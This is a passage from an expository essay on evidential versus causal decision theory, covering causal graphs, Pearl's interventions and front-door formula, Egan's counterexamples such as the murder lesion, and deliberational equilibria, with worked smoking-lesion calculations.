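Paying people to report their beliefs accurately can distort their reports. Economists have payment schemes under which an honest report maximises expected *money*. But suppose the agent's probability for the lesion is 0.8 and a pound is worth a quarter as much to her if she has the lesion as if she doesn't. Her best report under such a scheme is then 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2) = 0.5. Like her other choices, this report depends on both her probability and how much she values money in each state. An unpaid answer may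 be careless or dishonest, but it doesn't depend on how much she values the money.

Joyce's 1999 book on CDT starts from the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely, as well as her preferences. In the smoker's original table, suppose she judges that she is exactly as likely to have the lesion as not. The desirability of having it is 6.4, so under the Bolker and Jeffrey transformation its probability becomes 0.5 × (1 − 47.6*c*), which equals 0.5 only if *c* is zero. That one judgement rules out every alternative the transformation allowed and fixes P(L | S) at 0.8.

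## From 1993: causal graphs, and acts that both change and reveal a hidden state

In the cases so far, smoking has either caused the lesion or been a sign of it, even if the agent was unsure which. Smoking can also be both. A gene might incline people to smoke and raise the chance of the lesion, while smoking raises that chance further. An observer who knows that P(L | S) is 0.8 then doesn't know how much of that risk is due to smoking. With causal graphs, we can calculate the two contributions separately. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines set out the method in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), and Judea Pearl developed it at about the same time.

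### One factor for each variable

The arrows in a causal graph run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are the variables it influences, directly or through others. In this example, arrows run from the gene to both smoking and the lesion, and from smoking to the lesion.

The main assumption about such graphs is the causal Markov condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, once we know a variable's parents, no other variable tells us anything more about it, apart from its own descendants. The joint probability is then a product with one factor for each variable:

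P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

Writing *g*, *s* and *l* for the values of the gene, smoking and the lesion, this becomes

P(*g*, *s*, *l*) = P(*g*) × P(*s* | *g*) × P(*l* | *g*, *s*).

In larger graphs, the factorisation needs far fewer probabilities than a full table. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 probabilities, but if each variable causes only the next one, 19 are enough.

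With three variables and an arrow between each pair, it saves nothing, and P(*l*) × P(*s* | *l*) × P(*g* | *s*, *l*) would fit the same probabilities equally well. The first version is causal because we also assume that each factor describes a mechanism that could change while the others stay the same. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of its parents and a random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another. Forcing a variable to take a certain value replaces that variable's function and leaves the others unchanged.

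### Deleting the factor for the act

Suppose somebody makes everyone smoke. The factor P(*s* | *g*) no longer applies, because the gene has lost its influence over who smokes. Pearl writes do(*s*) for an intervention of this kind and calculates its effect by deleting that factor and keeping the others:

P(*g*, *l* | do(*s*)) = P(*g*) × P(*l* | *g*, *s*) = P(*g*, *s*, *l*) / P(*s* | *g*).

Deleting a factor from a product is the same as dividing by it. In any causal graph, a world *w* in which the agent does *a* therefore gets the weight

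P(*w* | do(*a*)) = P(*w*) / P(*a* | parents of *a*),

and a world in which she doesn't do *a* gets zero. Pearl notes that this is a special case of a theorem by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, which covers interventions that change several factors at once.

The new weights sum to one without rescaling. For each value of *g*, the factor P(*l* | *g*, *s*) sums to one over the values of *l*. That leaves the sum of P(*g*), which is also one. In a larger graph, we can sum over a variable that has no descendants, drop its factor because it sums to one, and repeat until no variables remain. If the act's factor had stayed in the product, the total would have been P(*s*), the probability of the act.

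As with Skyrms's formula, the divisor must be positive. If everyone with the gene smoked, the agent could not learn from statistics how abstaining affects carriers, and would need another source for P(*l* | *g*, *s*), such as a theory of how the gene works.

Conditioning and intervening both average over the values *p* that the act's parents might have:

P(*y* | *a*) = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *p*) × P(*p* | *a*)

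P(*y* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *p*) × P(*p*).

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Conditioning treats the act as evidence about its causes, while intervening does not. The two results are the same if the act's causes give no further information about *y* once we know the act, which is the condition Pearl gives. For example, if the gene affected the lesion only by making people smoke, P(*y* | *a*, *p*) would not depend on *p*. The results are also the same if the act is no evidence about its causes, as when a coin toss decides who smokes. In other cases they can agree only by coincidence.

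The formula also implies that an intervention changes the probabilities of only the act's descendants, so if the lesion is inborn, its probability stays at 0.5 whatever she does. And if she already knows the values of the act's parents, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same probabilities.

### When the gene and smoking both raise the risk

Suppose half the population has the gene, and the gene and smoking affect the risk of the lesion like this:

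| | Share who smoke | Chance of lesion with smoking | Chance of lesion without smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| No gene | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Smoking adds 0.2 to everyone's risk, and the gene adds 0.6 whether or not a person smokes. There are now eight worlds. EDT and CDT use the same divisors as when the lesion was inborn, with the gene in place of the lesion.

| World | Probability | EDT weight | CDT weight |
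|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, gene, lesion | 0.288 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Smokes, gene, no lesion | 0.032 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Smokes, no gene, lesion | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Smokes, no gene, no lesion | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Abstains, gene, lesion | 0.126 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Abstains, gene, no lesion | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Abstains, no gene, lesion | 0.042 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Abstains, no gene, no lesion | 0.378 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

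In both columns, the weights sum to one for each act. Adding the weights of the lesion worlds gives a conditional probability of a lesion of 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78 for smokers and 0.21 + 0.07 = 0.28 for abstainers. After an intervention, the probability is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 for smoking and 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.4 for abstaining.

The conditional probabilities differ by 0.5, of which 0.2 is the effect of smoking. The other 0.3 comes from the gene, since 80 per cent of smokers carry it compared with 30 per cent of abstainers, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

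Let being free of cancer be worth 100 as before, and let smoking be worth *b*.

| Method | Chance of lesion, smoking / abstaining | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | Smoke if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.78 / 0.28 | 22 + *b* | 72 | 50 |
| CDT | 0.6 / 0.4 | 40 + *b* | 60 | 20 |
| Overall rate for both acts | 0.48 / 0.48 | 52 + *b* | 52 | 0 |

If smoking is worth 10 to her, as assumed so far, she should abstain under both EDT and CDT. The two theories differ only if smoking is worth between 20 and 50 to her.

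The last row is a mistake on either theory. The overall rate of the lesion is 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.48 in a population where 40 per cent of people smoke. If everyone smoked, it would rise to 0.6. Someone might use 0.48 for both acts, perhaps because she has heard that causal decision theorists use unconditional probabilities. This removes the gene's 0.3 from the comparison, but it also removes the 0.2 that smoking itself adds.

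She could safely use unconditional probabilities for the gene, because her act can't influence it. Smoking is worth 10 + *b* with the gene and 70 + *b* without it, so its average value is 40 + *b*. This is Skyrms's calculation, with the gene as the hypothesis K. If a test revealed whether she had the gene, then under both theories she should smoke if *b* exceeded 20, whatever the result.

### Teaching everyone the same rule

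Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a graph with the same three arrows to compare how well decision theories work. He complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes judging a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made the whole population follow it. He proves that, by this measure, CDT does at least as well as EDT, provided that people's models are correct and that the theory they follow affects their utility only through their acts.

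In the mixed case with *b* = 30, everyone abstains under EDT, with an average utility of 60, and everyone smokes under CDT, with an average of 70. An evidentialist could object that the 0.78 and 0.28 describe the population before the policy, and that once everyone follows EDT, people with the gene no longer smoke more than others. But people have to choose with the statistics they have, and Sjölander assumes that an agent's model exists before she acts.

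He also proposes "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises her *own* utility under each act instead of the population's average. Suppose that smoking never prevents the lesion. Then 40 per cent of people would have the lesion whatever they did, 40 per cent would not, and 20 per cent would have it only if they smoked. If each person knew which group she was in, only the last group would abstain, and the average utility would be

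0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 84.

Sjölander proves that, under his assumptions, no theory does better. This is less surprising given that a correct personal model includes the fact that the smoker can't observe. CDT agents with the same knowledge would make the same choices, because Lewis's version already uses the agent's own probabilities for how the outcome depends on her act. The difference between 84 and 70 therefore reflects the value of the extra information more than the merits of a decision rule.

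The result also doesn't cover Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory the agent follows, because the theory then affects her winnings independently of her act. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, Sjölander's formula favours EDT if adopting CDT rather than EDT raises the probability of a two-box prediction by more than 0.001.

### Smoking, tar and an unmeasured genotype

The smoker could calculate 0.6 and 0.4 because she knew how common the gene was and how it affected the lesion. If nobody can measure the gene, a survey can show that 31.2 per cent of the population smoke and have the lesion, but not how many of the 60 per cent who abstain would have had it if they smoked. The probability of the lesion given do(S) could therefore be anything from 0.312 to 0.912. By the same reasoning, the probability given do(not-S) could be anything from 0.168 to 0.568. These ranges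 overlap, so a CDT agent who knew nothing else couldn't tell whether smoking was harmful.

Pearl showed that measuring something between the act and the outcome can solve this problem. His example is close to Fisher's hypothesis. An unobserved genotype causes both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Smoking leaves tar in the lungs, and the tar causes cancer. Pearl assumes that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and his graph has no arrow from the genotype to tar. Suppose a survey finds the following, with the lesion again standing in for cancer.

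| | Share of population | Share of group with lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes, has tar | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Smokes, no tar | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Abstains, has tar | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Abstains, no tar | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Tar is present in 80 per cent of smokers (0.32 / 0.4) and 20 per cent of abstainers (0.12 / 0.6). Because smoking and tar have no common cause, these are also the probabilities of tar when an intervention makes people smoke or abstain.

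About 70 per cent of people with tar have the lesion, compared with 32 per cent of those without tar. This difference overstates tar's effect on the lesion because most people with tar are smokers, who are more likely to have the genotype. We can correct for this by comparing people with and without tar separately among smokers and among abstainers, because in this graph the genotype is related to tar only through smoking. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the population gives a lesion probability of 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.6 with tar, and 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.4 without it.

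Putting the two stages together gives

P(L | do(S)) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and

P(L | do(not-S)) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44.

The general version, the front-door formula, is

P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × [Σ P(*y* | *x*′, *z*) × P(*x*′)],

where the outer sum is over amounts of tar *z* and the inner sum is over smoking habits *x*′. Nothing in it refers to the genotype. The survey figures above come from a population in which the genotype is as common as the gene in the mixed case and has the same effects, except that tar does the damage instead of smoking itself. Someone who could see the genotype would get the same 0.56 and 0.44.

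In the survey, 74 per cent of smokers and 32 per cent of abstainers have the lesion. Without the formula, an agent following EDT would therefore smoke only if smoking was worth more than 42 to her, whereas the threshold under CDT is 12. According to Pearl, the prevailing view in the statistical literature at the time was that measuring variables affected by the act was useless or even harmful.

The formula relies on the assumption that smoking damages the lungs only through tar. If smoking also added 0.1 to every smoker's risk in some other way, the same calculation would still give an effect of 0.12 when the true effect was 0.22. The survey would not reveal the error, since a genotype with a stronger effect could produce the same figures. The formula also requires some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it.

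### Is a choice an intervention?

In these calculations the smoker counts her own choice as an intervention, even though the gene influences what people choose. Pearl represents the intervention in the graph by adding a new parent of smoking, which can be set to "idle", "make her smoke" or "make her abstain". When it is idle, the gene influences smoking as usual; otherwise the new variable determines whether she smokes. Its setting is no evidence about the gene, since nothing in the graph causes it. The lesion's ordinary conditional probability is 0.6 given "make her smoke" and 0.78 given that she smokes while the variable is idle.

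In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek used this construction to argue that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their view, both sides can use Jeffrey's formula, but one conditions on an event and the other on an action to bring that event about. Reuben Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes their conclusion that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles", but on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016), Hitchcock takes up the idea that CDT should be understood through interventions and extends it to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers.

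If Glymour and Meek are right, a smoker who isn't sure whether she is intervening should presumably take a position between the two theories. Suppose she gives probability *r* to intervening, and her chance of smoking is the same whether or not she is intervening. The probability of the lesion is then 0.6*r* + 0.78(1 − *r*) given that she smokes, and 0.4*r* + 0.28(1 − *r*) given that she abstains. Smoking is worthwhile if *b* exceeds 50 − 30*r*. This threshold is 50 if she is certain she isn't intervening, 35 if she thinks the two equally likely, and 20 if she is certain she is intervening.

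A causal theorist should find this odd. Smoking adds 0.2 to her risk whatever led her to smoke, so the threshold under CDT should be 20 for every value of *r*. This suggests that the two theories do disagree about what matters in a choice, as well as about the facts.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes the interventionists' answer that only a choice free of the other factors in the graph is a genuine choice, and that norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the smoker should ignore the possibility that she isn't intervening and choose as if *r* were 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports similar views from Eells (2000), who thought a choice isn't genuine unless the decision screens off the act from the states correlated with it, and Hitchcock (1996), who advised agents to *pretend* that their acts are free of causal influence.

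In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent may have no intervention available. In a version of Newcomb's problem, earlier causes could completely determine what she does, and the predictor might make mistakes only because it sees those causes imperfectly. Nothing outside the graph could then set her act, but she would still have to decide. Schwarz adds that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have the kind of free will that would place their choices outside the causal order.

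He also considers a case in which an intervention exists but is the wrong thing to condition on. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. The fluctuations are independent of the prediction, so they technically count as interventions. But they are not something she does, and she has no reason to evaluate her options by supposing that a twitch will carry them out.

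Statisticians face a related problem when they use data about other people's acts to advise someone on her own. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start from models that only map actions to probabilities of outcomes, and ask what would justify treating an action as an intervention in a causal model. A symmetry assumption about how different cases respond to the same action might do so, but they think it is often implausible. They prefer to assume "precedent", meaning that what the decision maker can do has been done before and its consequences observed. Precedent can justify treating an action as an intervention when it is combined with an observed conditional independence and the assumption that causal mechanisms are independent of one another.

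### When an intervention is still evidence

Even if every choice is an intervention, conditioning on the choice doesn't always give the causal answer. It does in one case that looks difficult, from Stern's *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*. On Muggsy's planet, one gene makes people short and inclines them to smoke, and another makes people short and gives them lung cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short. He dislikes smoking, and smoking is harmless.

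Suppose each gene occurs independently in half the population, people are short exactly when they have at least one, and cancer occurs exactly when the cancer gene is present. As before, 64 per cent of people with the smoking gene smoke, compared with 16 per cent of those without it. Muggsy is short, so his probability of cancer is 2/3. Abstaining is some evidence that he lacks the smoking gene, which makes the cancer gene a more likely explanation of his height. His probability of cancer is about 0.77 given that he abstains and 0.56 given that he smokes. If freedom from cancer is worth 100, then under EDT he should smoke unless he dislikes smoking by more than about 21. Smoking and cancer are uncorrelated in the whole population, and they are correlated for Muggsy only because he knows he is short, which is a common *effect* of the two genes.

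Conditioning on an intervention solves Muggsy's problem. His height is not a descendant of his act, so knowing his height doesn't make the intervention evidence about either gene, and his probability of cancer is 2/3 whatever he does.

It doesn't solve Stern's birthweight problem, in which the agent knows something about an effect of her act. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Low weight can result from smoking or from a genetic condition, and the condition is more dangerous. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Suppose that one baby in ten has the condition, which always causes low weight, that smoking makes half the other babies underweight, and that nothing else causes low weight. If she abstains, the baby must have the condition. If she smokes, the probability that it has the condition is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. These probabilities are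 the same even if her choice is a perfect intervention. Jeffrey's formula then gives her a strong reason to smoke, although smoking doesn't affect whether the baby has the condition.

Uncertainty about chances can produce a false correlation without any oracle. Schwarz works through an example based on another of Stern's papers, which we can adapt to an inborn lesion. The smoker thinks two hypotheses equally likely. On one, the lesion has a chance of 0.9, and so does her intervening to smoke. On the other, both chances are 0.1. On each hypothesis the lesion and the intervention are independent. But if she intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90 per cent likely, and her probability for the lesion becomes

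0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she intervenes to abstain, it becomes 0.18. She is certain that her act doesn't influence the lesion and shares no cause with it, yet she would abstain unless smoking were worth more than 64 to her. Hitchcock's paper avoids such cases by considering only agents who are certain of a single causal model.

One solution is to treat each causal model as a hypothesis K in the formula of Skyrms and Lewis, so that the agent's act can't count as evidence for any of the models. The probability of the lesion is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts. Schwarz adds that if the hypotheses are detailed enough, the agent can go back to conditioning on the act itself within each one, instead of using interventions. The mixed case worked this way, with the gene as K.

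Stern looks for a solution that keeps Jeffrey's formula. He suggests that she has a genuine choice only if, just before she chooses, each option has the same chance of being chosen. Both hypotheses would then have to give smoking a chance of 0.5, so learning that she smokes would favour neither, and EDT and CDT would agree. Stern argues that a suitable constraint on chances also deals with the birthweight problem, but he doesn't claim to have settled whether such a constraint is true. Requiring equal chances is demanding, because people's genes, upbringing and habits do seem to incline them one way or another, and someone with a 64 per cent chance of smoking would ordinarily count as having a choice.

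Franz Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities, which are also conditional probabilities. This result therefore favours neither causal nor evidential decision theory. They disagree about which proposition an agent should condition on, and whether she needs causal knowledge to find it.

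### Leaving the computer alone

A defender of EDT might say that the conditional probabilities can include all the causal knowledge. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this approach "sophisticated" EDT. In effect, the agent holds fixed whatever might cause a misleading correlation between her act and the outcome, such as the gene or her craving for a cigarette. Vassend argues that this approach still leaves out some causal information, using an example with no predictor and no common cause of the act and the outcome.

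You have a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems obvious that you should leave it alone, because doing so won't affect how well it works and tampering with it will probably make it worse. You can reach this conclusion without precise probabilities.

Suppose the computer works when an internal setting matches its workload. The workload is high half the time and low half the time, and the computer adjusts the setting itself, correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The graph has the same shape as in the mixed case, with the workload influencing both the setting and the result. If you force the setting to "high" or "low", you break its link with the workload, and the computer works only half the time. If you go to the cinema instead, it works 90 per cent of the time.

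For CDT, doing nothing is the act that leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged. The computer originally has a 0.9 probability of working. Going to the cinema doesn't change that, but either kind of tampering reduces it to 0.5. Both of your reasons are true.

For EDT, the probability that the computer works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If you think there is a 10 per cent chance that you will force the setting to "high" and a 10 per cent chance that you will force it to "low", the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Tampering lowers this to 0.5, but going to the cinema raises it to 0.9. An average can't equal its largest value if any smaller value has positive weight. Vassend concludes that EDT can't accept both reasons together.

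Vassend says the argument doesn't assume that agents have probabilities for their own acts, only that their beliefs are consistent with some such probabilities. That isn't quite enough, because your beliefs could be consistent with a probability of one for going to the cinema, in which case the average is 0.9 and there is no contradiction. The proof must therefore also assume that tampering has a positive probability. This extra assumption is minor, since someone who is still deciding whether to tamper will normally give it some chance.

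EDT gives the right advice here, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. An evidentialist can give up the first reason and say that going to the cinema is good news about the computer, since it means you won't be tampering with it. That seems reasonable. If you learned that a clumsy friend had gone out for the evening, you would become more confident that your computer would still be working when you got home.

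Vassend considers this reply and thinks it has real drawbacks, since a theory should be able to represent an act as irrelevant to the outcome when it plainly is. He also considers an evidentialist who keeps two probability distributions, one for the computer by itself and one that includes her acts. This would work, but the natural explanation of the difference between them is causal. And if an evidentialist may use causal reasoning freely to choose her conditional probabilities, she could set P(L | S) equal to P(L | do(S)), and EDT would then differ from CDT only in name. In the mixed case, she would use 0.6 and 0.4, smoke whenever smoking was worth more than 20, and not need the tickle defence.

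## From 2007: acts as evidence about what they cannot change

CDT uses the same probabilities for the hypotheses K whichever act the agent is considering. In the smoking case this seems harmless, because a smoker is better off by 10 with or without the lesion. It matters more if the hidden state determines whether the act will succeed. An agent who keeps her earlier probabilities may then ignore that most people who choose the same act fail.

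### A lesion that spoils the aim

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in 2007) describes Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She has practised, her gun is reliable and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.

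Suppose that a shooter misses exactly when she has the lesion. A hit is worth 10 to Mary, a miss −30 and not shooting 0. (Egan gives a miss −10.) She gives the lesion a probability of 0.2, but 0.9 on the condition that she shoots. The value of shooting is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 under CDT, and

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−30) = −26 under EDT.

Both pairs of weights sum to one, so normalising doesn't determine which pair to use. Since not shooting is worth 0, Mary should shoot under CDT and refrain under EDT. Egan thinks shooting is clearly irrational. In general, he thinks an agent with two options shouldn't choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, although a large enough prize can justify taking an unlikely chance of winning it.

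Egan agrees with causal theorists that the smoker should smoke. If *x* is the probability of the lesion, smoking is better than abstaining by 10 for every *x*, whereas shooting is better than not shooting by 10 − 40*x*. A doctor who had seen the smoker's brain scan would tell her to smoke regardless of the result, but Mary's doctor would tell her to shoot only if her scan showed no lesion.

In Egan's other main case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he should press it if he now thinks he is probably not a psychopath. Egan reports that some people don't find it obvious that Mary would be irrational to shoot, but that nearly everyone agrees that Paul shouldn't press.

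Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. A causal theorist might welcome this and say that people who want Mary not to shoot are again favouring an act for what it is evidence of. But the theorist can't add that shooting is better whatever the hidden state, as smoking was for the smoker.

### Deliberating until the probabilities settle

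Mary's probability of 0.2 for the lesion depends on her thinking that she probably won't shoot. If she has a 0.9 chance of the lesion given that she shoots, her probability of shooting can't exceed 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Suppose the lesion has a probability of 0.1 given that she doesn't shoot, and let *p* be her probability of shooting. Then

P(L) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*,

and the value of shooting under CDT is 10 − 40 × P(L) = 6 − 32*p*.

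| Probability of shooting | Probability of lesion | CDT value of shooting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −26 |

Mary starts with the probabilities in the second row, where shooting looks better, so she leans towards shooting. Her inclination is evidence of the lesion, and as *p* rises the value of shooting falls. If *p* goes above 0.1875, not shooting looks better and she leans towards that instead. Her probabilities stop changing only at *p* = 0.1875, where both acts have a value of 0.

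Skyrms modelled deliberation of this kind in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) replied to Egan that in some problems rational deliberation ends with a probability distribution over the acts rather than a choice of one. The advice to shoot depended on beliefs Mary would no longer hold if she followed it, and a causal theorist can say that she should use all the evidence she has by the time she acts. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, likewise defends what he calls the "Simple Response", according to which Murder Lesion and similar problems aren't counterexamples to CDT.

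Under this reply, shooting is no longer recommended but is still permitted, because the two acts tie. If Mary shoots, she will immediately have reason to think she is going to miss. Arntzenius (2007) holds in *No Regrets* that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Unlike Joyce, he counts regret against an act that comes out of such deliberation. Schwarz describes a more radical view, on which decision theory primarily recommends a state of decision or indecision. On this view, Paul ought to be undecided. He couldn't rationally settle on pressing the button, because he would then think he was a psychopath, or on leaving it alone, because he would then think pressing was safe.

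Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an act. Mary's equilibrium also does worse on average than not shooting. If she shoots with a probability of 0.1875, and nine shooters in ten miss, her average result is 0.1875 × (−26), or about −4.9, whereas not shooting would give her 0 for certain. CDT still values the equilibrium at 0 because it gives the lesion a probability of 0.25 even in the case where she shoots. Benjamin Plommer (2015) argues that the "mixed" decision proposal, which he attributes to Arntzenius and Wallace, depends in many such cases on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively defends Joyce's alternative, which leads to a similar process of deliberation for a different reason.

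Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) instead ask how far each act falls short of being ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she does it. To score an act, they suppose that the agent does it and subtract the rival act's value from its own. For Mary, shooting scores −26 − 0 = −26 and not shooting scores 0 − 6 = −6, so she should not shoot. For the smoker, with lesion probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, smoking scores 30 − 20 = 10 and abstaining scores 70 − 80 = −10, so she should smoke. Egan wants both of these answers. But Jack Spencer (2023), cited in the encyclopedia, argues that the method sometimes forbids an act that the agent will perform, even though it has better prospects than every alternative given the information that performing it carries.

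In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood likewise designs a theory to accommodate Egan's cases while staying as close as possible to CDT. Such repairs may have drawbacks. According to the encyclopedia, Gallow (2024) argues that a theory that removes this kind of instability must give up the sure-thing principle, and Rhys Borchert and Spencer (2024) argue that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

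### Several equilibria, or none

If indecision counts as an equilibrium, a choice between two acts always has at least one equilibrium, provided that the values of the acts change smoothly with *p*. If one of the acts still looks at least as good as the other when the agent is certain she will do it, then choosing that act is an equilibrium. If each act looks worse than the other when she is certain she will do it, their values must be equal at some *p* in between, and being undecided at that *p* is an equilibrium. If only a definite choice counts, Mary has no equilibrium.

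The man fleeing Death has no stable choice between Damascus and Aleppo either, because if he is sure he will choose one, the other has higher causal expected utility. Suppose survival has a utility of 10, the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1, and Death predicts his choice correctly nine times in ten. If *p* is his probability of going to Aleppo, the causal expected utility is 8 − 8*p* for Aleppo and 1 + 8*p* for Damascus. Both equal 4.5 when *p* = 0.4375. But Death still finds him nine times in ten, so he should expect less than 4.5. Tossing a coin to decide would help him if Death couldn't predict how it landed.

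The case is also a problem for Egan, whose principle seems to rule out both acts. If the man goes to Aleppo, he confidently expects to do worse there than in Damascus, and if he stays, he confidently expects the reverse. Ahmed (2012) similarly objects that Egan's analysis implies that in some problems every option is irrational.

A friendly predictor produces the opposite difficulty. Suppose he puts 10 in the left box if he expects the agent to take the left box, or 5 in the right box if he expects her to take the right box, and his predictions are correct nine times in ten. If *p* is her probability of taking the left box, the left box is worth 1 + 8*p* and the right box is worth 4.5 − 4*p*. If *p* starts above about 0.29, she becomes increasingly sure of taking the left box and ends with an expected 9. If it starts below about 0.29, she settles on the right box and expects 4.5.

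The two equilibria are equally stable, and her initial inclination determines which one she reaches. Once she has settled on the right box, CDT does not favour switching to reach the better equilibrium, because she thinks there is only a 0.1 chance of money in the left box and CDT therefore values switching at 1. The encyclopedia describes how to choose among several such options as an open question, though Paul Weirich (2004) has proposed a method.

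There can even be infinitely many equilibria. In a case from Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, a perfect predictor puts $100 in each of two boxes if he expects you to take the left box, and $10 in each if he expects you to take the right. Whatever your probability *p* of going left, both boxes are worth 10 + 90*p* dollars, so deliberating gives you no reason to change *p*, and every value of *p* is an equilibrium. Under EDT, the left box is worth $100 and the right box $10, so you would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right.

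Gallow thinks the attraction of the left box is an illusion. You control how confident it is rational for you to be that the boxes hold $100, and you mistake this for control over what they hold. A friend who could see inside would think you were throwing away $90, because both boxes hold the same sum. An evidentialist can reply that people who pay $90 for the left box leave with $10, as do people who take the right box for free, and that people who pay less than $90 leave with more. As in Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about whether that comparison is relevant.

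### Should an agent have probabilities for her own acts?

All these calculations use *p*, the agent's probability for her own act. Spohn and Levi deny that a deliberating agent should have one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Levi holds that deliberation crowds out prediction. On his view, Newcomb's problem and the evidential and causal theories that address it all rest on a mistake.

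The usual argument, which Spohn also makes, concerns bets. Suppose the smoker is almost certain to smoke, and smoking is worth 10 more to her than abstaining. Someone offers her a bet that costs 5 and pays 50 if she abstains. She accepts it and abstains, which leaves her 35 better off than if she had declined the bet and smoked. The bet gave her a reason to abstain, so her accepting it shows only what she wanted. An observer who read her probabilities off her bets would wrongly conclude that she had thought abstaining at least 10 per cent likely.

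Another difficulty arises if the smoker is certain that she will choose rationally. Once she sees that smoking is rational, she must give abstaining a probability of zero. It is then unclear in what sense she is still choosing.

Joyce (2002) replies that an agent can have a probability that bets can't measure. The encyclopedia compares the bet to a thermometer that warms or cools the liquid it is in. The liquid had a temperature before anyone measured it, and the smoker may have had an opinion about whether she would smoke before anyone offered her a bet. She needs such an opinion to decide whether to buy a lighter. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to the evidence she had beforehand, because those beliefs can support themselves. When she decides to smoke, she gains new evidence that she will.

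Abandoning act probabilities would affect some theories more than others. EDT divides by P(*a*), so an agent who is certain that she won't smoke can't evaluate smoking by ordinary conditioning. She can still use the probabilities of counterfactuals to compare 60 with 50 in the inborn case, and Joyce says that this is why CDT need not assign probabilities to acts. But without act probabilities, a causal decision theorist would have to give up the equilibrium reply to Egan, which requires Mary's confidence that she has the lesion to change with her probability of shooting.

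Skyrms's version of CDT has its own problem, because it divides by the probability of the act under each hypothesis, which can be zero. Suppose half the population has an inborn lesion, and everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. There are no worlds where someone smokes without the lesion, so the formula has nothing to average for smoking under "no lesion". If the agent drops that hypothesis, her weights for smoking sum to 0.5. If she then rescales them to sum to one, smoking is worth 10, and by the same method abstaining is worth 100. These are EDT's values. Counterfactuals and imaging still give 60 for smoking and 50 for abstaining, since she can ask what would happen if a healthy person smoked even if none ever does.

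### When the past settles the act

That escape is harder if the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, suggests that an agent should try to choose A over B if and only if A would be better under the true dependency hypothesis. He points out that if determinism holds, the true hypothesis is incompatible with one of the two acts, barring miracles. The agent does not perform that act in any possible world where the hypothesis is true, so the act has no ordinary utility under that hypothesis to compare with the other's.

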